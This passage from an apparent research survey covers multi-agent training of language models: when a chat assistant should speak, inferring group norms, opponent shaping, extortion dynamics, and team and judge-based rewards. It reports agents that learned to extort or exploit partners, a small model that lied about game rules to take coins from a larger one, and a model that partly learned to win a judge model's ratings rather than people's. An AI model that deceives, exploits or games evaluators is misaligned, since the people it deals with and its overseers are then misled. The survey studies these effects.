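In 86% of the cases where the assistant speaks, nobody has addressed it directly, so a model can't succeed just by detecting its name.

Nama and colleagues first fine-tuned several models to imitate these decisions. They then trained one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, further with reinforcement learning. In slightly simplified notation, the reward was:

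R = R_accuracy + R_timing + R_type − λ · R_interruption

R_accuracy is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. R_timing includes a small bonus for speaking no more than two turns early. R_type adds 0.3 if another model judges that the assistant spoke for the right reason. R_interruption is 1 when the assistant speaks out of turn, and λ sets the size of this extra penalty.

The model should stay silent in about 87% of the test examples. The table below uses the reported error rates to show what it would do in 100 typical turns, where it should stay silent in 87 and speak in 13.

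| Llama-3.1-8B | Interruptions | Welcome contributions | Missed chances to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning (λ = 0.5) | 20 | 11 | 2 |

Before training, the model speaks on three turns out of four. After imitation training, it speaks so rarely that it misses more than half of its chances to contribute. Reinforcement learning leads it to take most of the chances it had missed, but about two thirds of its contributions are then interruptions.

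Nama and colleagues credit the improvement to a reward that treats the two errors differently, but one of their comparisons suggests another cause. With R_accuracy alone, the model missed 20% of its chances to speak and interrupted on 21% of the turns when it should have stayed silent. With the full reward, the averages over three runs were 19% and 23%. The full reward's extra penalty also discourages speaking, yet the model spoke more with it.

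The change probably came from the mix of examples. During reinforcement learning, half the examples in each batch called for speaking, compared with about 14% of the whole dataset. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch explains some of the interruptions. Fine-tuning on a balanced mix might have had much the same effect.

The task was harder when models also had to write what the assistant would say, and fine-tuned models then missed 74% to 79% of their chances to speak. A much larger model hardly improved the timing, perhaps because the labels are somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo decided where the assistant spoke, and a remark two turns later might have been just as welcome.

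### Asking the people who were in the chat

Asking the participants is a better way to find out when a remark is welcome. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people discuss research or plan a trip or event in group chats of two to four. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. For each message, they marked the best turn for it to appear and the range of turns they would have accepted, or said it should not appear at all.

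Group members all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone who placed the message would have accepted. Datasets that label only one moment as correct therefore often count acceptable timing as a mistake.

The researchers gave the messages to 15 models and asked when to send them. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and could not take a message back. Laypeople who had not been in the conversations did the same task.

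| | Matched someone's ideal turn | Within someone's accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Laypeople, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, after reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |

The average model did worse than laypeople, but the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did not, matching an ideal turn 32.8% of the time in the live version. The most common mistake was speaking too soon. Models sent 46% of their messages before any participant would have accepted them and only 1% too late, while laypeople sent 40% too soon. Of the models' explanations for sending a message, 93% cited its relevance and almost none mentioned the option of waiting.

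Part of the difficulty is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 3% chance of wrongly sending a message at each turn, and the errors are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 turns is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. An interruption rate that looks low for a single turn, such as the 4% after fine-tuning on When2Speak, can therefore disrupt many conversations. Wang and colleagues tested only models that had not been specifically trained in when to speak, so it remains unclear whether training on synthetic conversations would help with real ones.

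A fixed rule can partly correct a model's tendency to speak too soon. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki et al., 2026) describes a voice assistant for meetings, built around an existing open model. The assistant compares what people say with a document they have shared, and speaks only if an error or a gap persists for more than a turn. In synthetic discussions, it stayed silent in 97% of the cases where participants corrected themselves, and it pointed out 91% of the missing facts and 77% of the uncorrected errors. In live meetings with 23 people, participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for someone to call on it.

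Developers may not need to train a model when to speak if software can check whether there is a problem to fix. A similar check for when a remark might calm an argument would be much harder to write.

### Inferring a group's unwritten rules

A well-timed message can still break a group's norms. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether eight models could infer an unstated norm from a group's past conversations.

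Suppose the friends in a group chat always answer bad news with a practical next step. When Priya writes that her landlord is selling her flat, Tom asks when her lease ends. When Tom fails his driving test, Mei tells him that cancelled slots come up on Monday mornings. The other twenty messages are about dinner. Then Mei writes that she didn't get the job she wanted, and it is the model's turn to reply.

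This group's norm excludes sympathy, so a typical assistant's reply, "I'm so sorry, you deserved it", breaks it. "Did they say whether you can reapply?" follows the norm, but sending both sentences would break it. In a similar scenario from the test, a student reports that her exam mark has dropped from 72 to 45. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by asking whether the marks for each part had changed too. Qwen2.5-72B failed because it began with "That's rough, Elena".

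The test has 38 such scenarios, each with two or three demonstrations of the norm. To make sure ordinary politeness was not enough to pass, the researchers removed the demonstrations and discarded any scenario that an earlier Gemini model still answered correctly. They then gave each model three attempts per scenario and counted the scenario as a success if at least two attempts followed the norm. In one condition, the prompt also hinted that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

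| Model | No hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |

Fable 5 and Gemini could evidently infer many of the norms but often did not follow them without a hint. This supports the earlier suggestion that finished models have learned more about groups than their behaviour usually reflects. The hint helped the other six models much less, and they may need more training. In a separate trial, prompts that told models to find similar earlier messages and copy the response could bring scores close to the maximum, so the main difficulty seems to be recognising that those messages show how to behave.

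The differences between the models that scored in the middle mean little with only 38 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own, though human checkers agreed with 85 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed, and a second model produced the same overall pattern.

Winiarek and colleagues did not have people take the test, which matters because two or three examples are weak evidence of a norm. Mei's friends might be brisk about driving tests but gentle about lost jobs, so a considerate newcomer could reasonably offer sympathy.

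### When a group's norm is a bad one

Mei might also need some sympathy, however her friends usually respond. A LoSoNA score measures only whether a reply follows the norm. One of the test's 22 norms requires members to defend anyone under attack, and another requires them to state assessments without hedging. A model gets the same credit for following either, although the second could lead an assistant to present guesses as facts.

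Winiarek and colleagues warn that agents that infer norms better may also copy harmful behaviour and manipulate people more effectively. The first danger is plausible because models tested on SDARE-Bench already reproduced stigma more often when more of the group endorsed it. Developers who train models to fit in should probably include groups whose norms the model ought to resist.

A model can also use good timing for bad ends. When2Speak rewards a model for matching a label, whether or not the group benefits. Wang and colleagues note that we can't tell even from participants' own preferences whether a message would have improved the discussion. The assistants in these studies also have nothing to gain by interrupting or by helping one member at another's expense, so learning when to speak gives them little practice at cooperating when they would gain by defecting.

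## Whether self-interested agents trained together learn to cooperate

When agents are trained together with ordinary reinforcement learning, each for its own reward, they usually learn to defect. Supporters of multi-agent training expect them to learn cooperation, because playing against each other gives them practice at resisting the temptation to defect. Researchers have spent years looking for changes to the training that would lead the agents to cooperate.

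### Ordinary reinforcement learning drifts towards greed

Piche and colleagues trained language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. The models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of this game, so the researchers called the two moves A and B and did not name the game.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players can see all the values. They state at the same time how many items they want to keep. If their requests add up to more than the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

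Trust-and-Split applies the same rule to ten coins but hides the values. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends a message before making its request. The game then reveals both hands and requests, which exposes any lies.

If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the payoffs are 100 and 0, an average of 50. Each player can expect the winning hand half the time, so over many rounds both do much better if the player with the losing hand always asks for nothing. In any single round, though, that player gains 5 points by asking for all ten.

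Copies of a model played each other, and training judged each copy's moves only by the points that copy earned. To do this, an algorithm needs to know how much better a move turned out than expected, a quantity called its advantage. For a single reply, a developer can generate several replies to the same prompt and compare their scores. In a ten-round game every message changes what follows, so repeating this at each step would take far too much computing. Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of K complete games from the same random seed, which meant that every game in a group dealt the same hands or item values. The advantage at round t is:

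Aₜ = Gₜ − (average Gₜ in the other K − 1 games)

Gₜ is the discounted sum of the agent's points from round t onwards. If an agent earns 300 in one game and 240, 260 and 280 in the other three, its advantage in the first game is 300 minus the average of the other three, or 300 − 260 = 40. Since the deal was the same, the difference comes from how the agents played.

In all three games, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up earning what greedy players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma they started above that level, and training lowered their earnings to it. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling to the same level. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands, so both players knew who should get the coins. But this gave neither a reason to ask for fewer, and both still asked for all of them.

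This result casts doubt on the hope that cooperative habits learned from human text will keep models cooperative. Huynh and colleagues found that models with no stated goal often contributed a fair share even when it helped nobody, but training each agent on its own reward may remove such habits.

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the points that both earn. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum of 50. When they met greedy agents, however, they averaged 17.5 points while the greedy agents averaged 50.6, because they had learned to step aside and kept doing so even when the other agent took advantage of it. They lacked robustness to exploitation, which means cooperating without letting a selfish co-player profit from it. Agents that deal with strangers need to both cooperate and resist exploitation, and they did not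 learn to do both when trained on either their own reward or the shared total.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

The best-known remedy started with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Where ordinary learners treat the other agent as fixed, their method, LOLA, makes an agent take account of how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns, an approach now called opponent shaping. The agent chooses its policy to maximise:

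V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, V₁ is the first agent's expected return, and Δθ₂ is the change that the second agent's next learning step will make. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the second agent learns from how the first one treats it. Punishing a defection may lower the first agent's reward now, but if it makes the second agent's next update favour cooperation, later gains can make up for the loss.

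In Foerster and colleagues' version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 point a round under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners lost an average of 1.98 points a round, while pairs of LOLA agents lost 1.06. The LOLA agents were not programmed to play tit-for-tat, but their play matched it 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners.

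When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 a round and the learner lost 1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more. Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA therefore help an agent get more from a co-player, and whether that produces fair cooperation depends on the co-player.

LOLA also had practical faults. It needed access to the other agent's parameters. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and lose points when the other takes their colour, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour. Each agent also assumed that the other was an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt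 in return. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules the method out for large language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. They built on *LOQA* (2024), which influences how much each possible action is worth to the co-player instead of simulating the co-player's next update. Advantage Alignment changes only the weight that training gives to each action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this weight is the agent's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces it with:

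A\*ₜ = Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ, summing over all earlier rounds k < t

Bₜ is the co-player's advantage at round t, γ is a discount factor, and β determines how much the extra term counts. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. The action becomes more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and cooperating in some round costs the agent a little (an own advantage of −0.5) but helps the co-player a lot (+2). Defecting has the opposite effects. The weights are:

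| | Past sum of +1 | Past sum of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 + (2 × 1) = +1.5 | −0.5 + (2 × −1) = −2.5 |
| Defect | 0.5 + (−2 × 1) = −1.5 | 0.5 + (−2 × −1) = +2.5 |

Ordinary training would discourage cooperation in both columns, because cooperation would have a weight of −0.5 in each. With the extra term, training reinforces cooperation when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent and discourages it when they have gone badly.

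The past matters because the co-player tends to repeat choices that worked out well for it. The agent therefore benefits from rewarding good treatment by the co-player and punishing bad treatment. Duque and colleagues trained small networks that learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, LOLA works by multiplying the two agents' advantages in much the same way.

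They also prove that the method stops changing agents' policies once they reach a Nash equilibrium, because all the advantages are then zero, and they present this as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method does not move agents out of it once they have settled there. Whether agents learn to cooperate therefore depends a good deal on what happens early in training.

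*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) explains why small networks tend to move towards cooperation at the start of training. A second network usually estimates how well the agent will do, and these estimates lag behind while the agent is improving. Most results then look better than expected, so the past sum is positive and training favours actions that help the co-player. This explanation probably doesn't apply to the language models, because the group baseline has no such network and its advantages average to zero. The language models' cooperative habits at the start of training may have helped instead.

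### What Advantage Alignment taught language models

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. As in other self-play systems, the model also played against its own past versions, in about half the games, so that it would not forget how to handle old strategies. The researchers trained only a small add-on to the model, so saving many past versions took little storage.

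The table shows average points per round over eight training runs. Where the two players differ, the first number is the score of the agent named first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
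| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The agents got most of the benefit of cooperating with each other and lost very little to greedy players. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a player that always defected. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked about as well in that game but not in the other two, where it is less obvious what counts as cooperating.

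In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which the averages obscure. The other six Trust-and-Split runs must therefore have averaged about 46 points, close to the maximum. A developer could discard the failed runs, but would first have to check every run for greedy play.

Piche and colleagues also removed one component at a time and ran each test three times. Without the extra term in the weight, agents became greedy in every run, even with the past versions as opponents. Without the past versions, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but did just as well as before in Trust-and-Split. Without the group baseline, they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make results noisy.

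A harder test of robustness is to let another agent train against a fixed one. Piche and colleagues first used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, as the fixed agent, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small Qwen model began to exploit it. Sometimes the Qwen model insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with this. The Qwen model exploited GPT-5 nano in a similar way after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. When the learner trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, it could not exploit them and learned to cooperate.

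So a frozen model that is merely agreeable can be exploited by anyone able to practise against it. This strengthens the case for training agents to reciprocate, since other companies can study deployed models for as long as they like.

The bottom row of the payoff table is less encouraging. Full cooperation in Split No-Comm would give each player roughly 128 points. Against a partner that always cooperated, the trained agent took 134 and left the partner with about 103, so it gained about 6 points while the partner lost about 25. It had learned to cooperate when defection would bring retaliation but take a little extra otherwise. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the first work to try shaping with language models, trained one agent to steer what its co-player learned. According to Piche and colleagues, such agents can lead opponents into outcomes that leave those opponents open to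 exploitation.

The method also needs careful tuning. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably kept agents from acting greedily, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, agents can inflate the extra term by doing badly themselves, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. When they used the Trust-and-Split settings on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Other settings might have worked, but a developer can only choose them by knowing what cooperation looks like in the game.

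Training also requires the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. These are easy to get when both players are copies of one model, and the agent no longer needs them once training ends. But a family's assistant could not keep learning this way from a travel company's booking agent unless the company disclosed how it scored its agent's results.

### Learning from a mixed pool of partners

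Weis and colleagues at Google avoid this requirement. Each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, and cooperation comes from the choice of partners.

Their work follows *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), which divided agents into two kinds. Naive agents updated their policies after every batch of games and remembered only the current game. Learning-aware agents could look back over a long series of games, see how their co-players changed, and learn from the total reward across the series. A learning-aware agent can therefore discover that its current actions affect what a naive partner does later. This arrangement works, but it requires someone to decide which agents are naive.

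Weis and colleagues argue that one agent can both adapt to its partner within a game, as a language model adapts to its prompt, and change slowly between games as training updates its parameters. They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

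Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other.

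The researchers then took the process apart to explain why:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to the best response.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's willingness to adapt, so that the frozen agent cooperated on unfair terms.
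3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training picked up the change, from one game to the next.

An example shows what extortion means here. Suppose agent A cooperates in three rounds out of four as long as B always cooperates, and defects for good if B ever stops. If B always cooperates, both agents get 1 point in three rounds, and in the fourth A gets 2 and B gets −1. A averages 1.25 points per round and B averages 0.5. B is being cheated, but defecting would bring its average close to 0, so an agent that simply looks for its best response will accept.

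If A tries to extort another extorter, the other agent won't accept the bad terms, but it does respond to incentives. Each can get more cooperation only by making cooperation worthwhile for the other. Both gain little at first, so both have plenty of room to improve.

Two changes to the training removed the effect. When learning agents met only other learning agents, they ended up in mutual defection. They also defected when the researchers told each agent at the start of a game what strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. An agent with this information has no need to watch and adapt, so its partner can't shape how it adapts.

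The explanation fits these experiments well, but cooperation was not equally stable with the two learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues used. In one, the agent predicts how the next 15 rounds would go and favours moves that lead to good results. The other is a standard reinforcement learning method. Agents using either algorithm learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. But when two extorters trained only against each other, some pairs using the standard method moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection.

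### What the Google experiment did and didn't train

The learning agents were small recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, with an internal state of 128 numbers. They were not trained on any text, and they could only cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrongly reported that the technique works by "training an LLM agent" against a mixed pool.

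Weis and colleagues suggest that their method should suit large language models, which already adapt to their prompts and learn from varied data. Meulemans, who also worked on the newer study, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, by training a model with partners that differ in their prompts, fine-tuning or policies.

The results from Piche and colleagues partly support this suggestion. Their models, trained with a version of GRPO, became greedy when they played only against copies of themselves, as the small networks did without the fixed strategies. Adding past versions of the model was not enough to prevent this. Past versions may be too similar, and many of them would already be greedy. Random strategies in the prisoner's dilemma include some that reward cooperation and some that punish it, so an agent has a good reason to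 find out which kind it is playing. Random text isn't a strategy, so making an equally varied pool for negotiations in ordinary language would take much more work.

Training a language model in a mixed pool on Trust-and-Split would be a fairly direct test. Piche and colleagues estimate that one run of their method in that game takes about 48 hours on a single high-end chip, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

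### Whether mutual extortion leads to the right kind of cooperation

Arguably, it doesn't matter much how agents came to cooperate. Trade between strangers also depends partly on each side's ability to walk away or retaliate, and most people don't consider that extortion. An agent that gives in to every demand would serve its owner badly and reward whoever makes the demands. If two agents of equal strength cooperate in every round, each gets the same payoff as it would if both were generous.

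However, this mechanism depends on the agents being equally strong. In the second step of Weis and colleagues' analysis, one agent kept learning while the other's parameters were frozen, and the frozen agent got the worse outcome. Most deployed language models are in the frozen agent's position because their parameters stay fixed between releases, although they adapt within a conversation. A competitor with enough computing power could train against one for weeks. Piche and colleagues found a very similar result with GPT-OSS-120B, although their learner won by lying about the rules rather than by extortion in the strict sense.

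People also adapt to their partners, so an agent trained to extort adaptable partners may always leave a person with a slightly unfair arrangement as their best option. No people took part in these experiments, so it isn't known whether the agents would treat them this way. But the agents had learned to treat partners according to what they could get from them. Partway through training, they tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and they mostly defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, did not reciprocate, so a partner that always forgives would presumably do badly.

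This kind of cooperation seems suitable when a family's assistant haggles with a booking agent over a fare, provided the two are about equally capable. It seems wrong for the assistant's dealings with the family. A self-interested agent would have no reason to consider the interests of a grandmother who never complains, but a good assistant would look after them anyway. Opponent shaping can teach an agent when generosity benefits it, but concern for people who cannot retaliate has to come from some other part of its training.

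### More than two players

Neither Piche and colleagues nor Weis and colleagues went beyond two players. Researchers have tried opponent shaping in larger groups, but only with small networks.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents eat apples from shared bushes. Apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so a group that eats too fast destroys its own supply. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, the best Advantage Alignment agent from ten runs scored 1.63, and the best rival method scored 0.94. A typical Advantage Alignment run may have done worse.

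The agents' learned behavior depended heavily on β. At 0.5, agents in most runs ate apples as fast as possible. At 1, agents each guarded a bush, ate with moderate restraint and zapped anyone who came near. This policy scored best. At 2, they moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This was the most cooperative policy and produced the most for the group, but it wasn't the most robust, because greedy agents easily exploited it.

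Duque and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which five companies and three investors make decisions over 100 years. Companies can spend money to reduce the risk of climate disasters, which benefits everyone. Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than ordinary learners, and the method still worked with up to ten agents. Agents rewarded for the group's total wealth failed to find good policies in groups of more than four, possibly because each agent's contribution is harder to detect in a larger total.

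Two details weaken this apparently strong evidence for larger groups. The simulation originally posed little of a social dilemma, so the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Ordinary learners then spent more on protection than the Advantage Alignment agents did, but they should have spent less if free-riding had been the main problem. The Advantage Alignment agents did better because they spent at the right moments and shared the cost, which suggests that they learned to coordinate more than to resist the temptation to free-ride.

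Results with other shaping methods are worse. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) put shaping agents into four kinds of social dilemma with three to five players. A single shaper among ordinary learners usually raised the group's total payoff, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. In every three-player game, the shaper exploited the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers. When most members were shapers, the total payoff fell because they took too much from the few remaining ordinary learners. Adding shapers did not help in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

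The formula for Advantage Alignment suggests a further difficulty with groups. With several co-players, the extra term becomes:

β · γ · (sum of the agent's own past advantages) · (sum of all the co-players' current advantages)

The agent's past is summed into a single number that applies equally to all its co-players. Suppose an agent shares a fishery with six others, and one of them overfishes. The agent's past sum turns negative, and the extra term favours any action that hurts a co-player, whether or not that co-player overfished. This doesn't matter with two players, because there is only one possible culprit. In a larger group, punishing co-players who have cooperated gives them less reason to continue. The agents that zapped everyone who approached their bush may have learned this indiscriminate defence, although zapping could also be a sensible way to protect apples from strangers.

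## Where the reward comes from in teams, social games and groups of people

In the games that researchers use to study opponent shaping, the software gives each agent its own points, but most group work has no such scores. Several contributors may produce a single report or holiday plan, and perhaps nobody can say exactly how good it is. A developer who wants to train models on such work has to choose a source of reward, and that choice largely determines what the models learn. Researchers have scored a team's finished product, asked another language model to judge a conversation, used games whose rules decide the winner, and combined the preferences of several people.

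### One score for a whole team

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of small language models to write text and code together. Their method, MAGRPO, extends GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. In each attempt, every agent sees only its own instructions and writes its part, and a program scores the combined work. The advantage is an attempt's score minus the average across all attempts at the task, much as in the games that Piche and colleagues used, but here every agent on the team gets the same advantage. Computing it requires everyone's results in one place, but after training each agent acts on its own observations, so the team needs no coordinator.

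In the coding task, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote a main function to use it. The reward had four levels: including both functions, writing valid code, the number of tests passed, and a bonus if the main function used the helper. Each level counted only if the agents had met the requirements of the earlier ones. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems, and the researchers built CoopHumanEval from problems that divide naturally into parts. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

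| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion parameters | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model, fine-tuned alone | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two models with 3 billion parameters each, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The pair after MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The pair after MAGRPO, with error reports and a second turn | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Untrained models performed much worse when they split the work, because the main agent had to guess what the helper would do. Training recovered most of the loss on ordinary problems, and the trained pair outperformed the larger model on problems that suit two authors. The bottom row is a less fair comparison because the single models got no error reports.

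The writing tasks show how much depends on what the reward measures. In one, two agents summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The reward depended on the lengths of the summaries, how many words they shared and whether they used linking words. Training raised the pair's total reward from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum, mostly because the agents got the lengths right. No part of the reward measured accuracy, and Liu and colleagues call the measures simple approximations. The result is good evidence that two agents can learn to coordinate a format without talking, but it provides little evidence about whether they wrote better summaries.

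The cooperation bonus had a similar weakness. Some HumanEval problems, such as measuring the length of a string, are too small to divide. The main agent could still earn the bonus by calling the helper and passing on its answer, which the program rewards as teamwork even though it adds nothing. The researchers built CoopHumanEval partly to avoid this.

A shared score also doesn't show who earned it. Suppose four attempts at a problem score 90, 40, 70 and 40. The average is 60, so the attempt that scored 90 has an advantage of +30. If its helper function was poor and the main function succeeded only because it contained a backup, training will still make the poor helper more likely. If an attempt scored 40 because its main function was faulty, training will discourage the helper too, even if the helper was perfect.

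Over many attempts these mistakes tend to cancel out, because good helpers appear more often in successful attempts, but larger teams need more attempts. If n agents contribute equally and independently to the score, each accounts for 1/n of its variance. The share of the variation in an agent's reward that is unrelated to its own actions is therefore half in a team of two and 90% in a team of ten. This may help explain why, in the climate simulation by Duque and colleagues, agents rewarded for total wealth did badly in larger groups.

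A developer can reduce the noise by changing one agent's contribution while holding the others fixed. For two agents with four responses each, that means scoring up to 16 combinations, which is easy when a program runs the tests. This method is much harder to use in a long conversation, where changing one message changes everything after it.

Despite this problem, a shared score can teach skills that are difficult to demonstrate. For example, an assistant should be able to choose between answering from memory, using a tool and hedging. The right choice depends on which questions that particular model can answer reliably from memory, so good examples are hard to write. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put models in groups and rewarded each group for reaching correct answers. A model that presents a guess as fact can mislead its teammates and lower its own reward.

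*Collaborative Reasoner* (Ni, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives credit to particular messages. Two agents discuss a problem with a known answer and have to agree on a solution. The researchers built training data from the turns that led a partner to accept the correct solution. Before this training, models working together often failed on problems they could solve alone. They attribute this to social behaviours that models pick up in their usual post-training. For example, a model that has learned to please users may give in too easily to a partner that is wrong.

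According to the later, published version of *Collaborative Reasoner*, models trained on these conversations scored up to 16.7 percentage points higher than the same models fine-tuned to reason alone. Human evaluators also found that the conversation-trained models disagreed more effectively. This is encouraging for group data, but the researchers could only make sure that successful persuasion in the training data led to the right answer because that answer was known in advance. Training a model to be more persuasive may also make it more persuasive when it is wrong.

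### A language model as the judge

Many conversations have no right answer to check. SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for social tasks, gives each of two characters a private goal. In one task, Sam wants to convince Mia to join a trip after she has declined. Language models play both characters, and another model rates each character on seven dimensions, including how believable it was, what happened to the relationship, and how far it achieved its goal, which is scored from 0 to 10.

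*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turned these ratings into training data. GPT-4 wrote new tasks, and either GPT-4 or the much smaller Mistral-7B played both characters. Mistral-7B then learned to imitate the conversations in which GPT-4 had given a character a high score for achieving its goal. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the trained model at 5.71 and itself at 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew during training, so the model had partly learned to get high ratings from GPT-4.

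Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, wanted a more precise signal than one rating per conversation. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and gives a character an overall score, G.
2. It also gives each of that character's utterances a share of the credit, α, between 0 and 1. The utterance's reward is G × α.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, since during training the rest of the conversation has not happened yet.
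4. The policy, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, learns by reinforcement from the reward model's scores.

Suppose Sam's conversation scores 9. If Sam's offer to change the dates won Mia over, that message might have an α of 1 and a reward of 9. Some small talk with an α of 1/3 would get a reward of 3.

Dividing credit among the utterances made a large difference. A model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 for achieving its goals on the hard tasks. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 5.61 when every utterance received the whole conversation's score, but raised it to 7.21 when each utterance received separate credit. Team rewards risk the same problem, because giving every agent the team's score is much like giving every utterance the conversation's score. When GPT-4o had to assign credit without seeing how the conversation ended, training did no better than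 imitation.

Yu and colleagues then averaged three rewards, for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. They also asked people to rate how well the trained models achieved their goals:

| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

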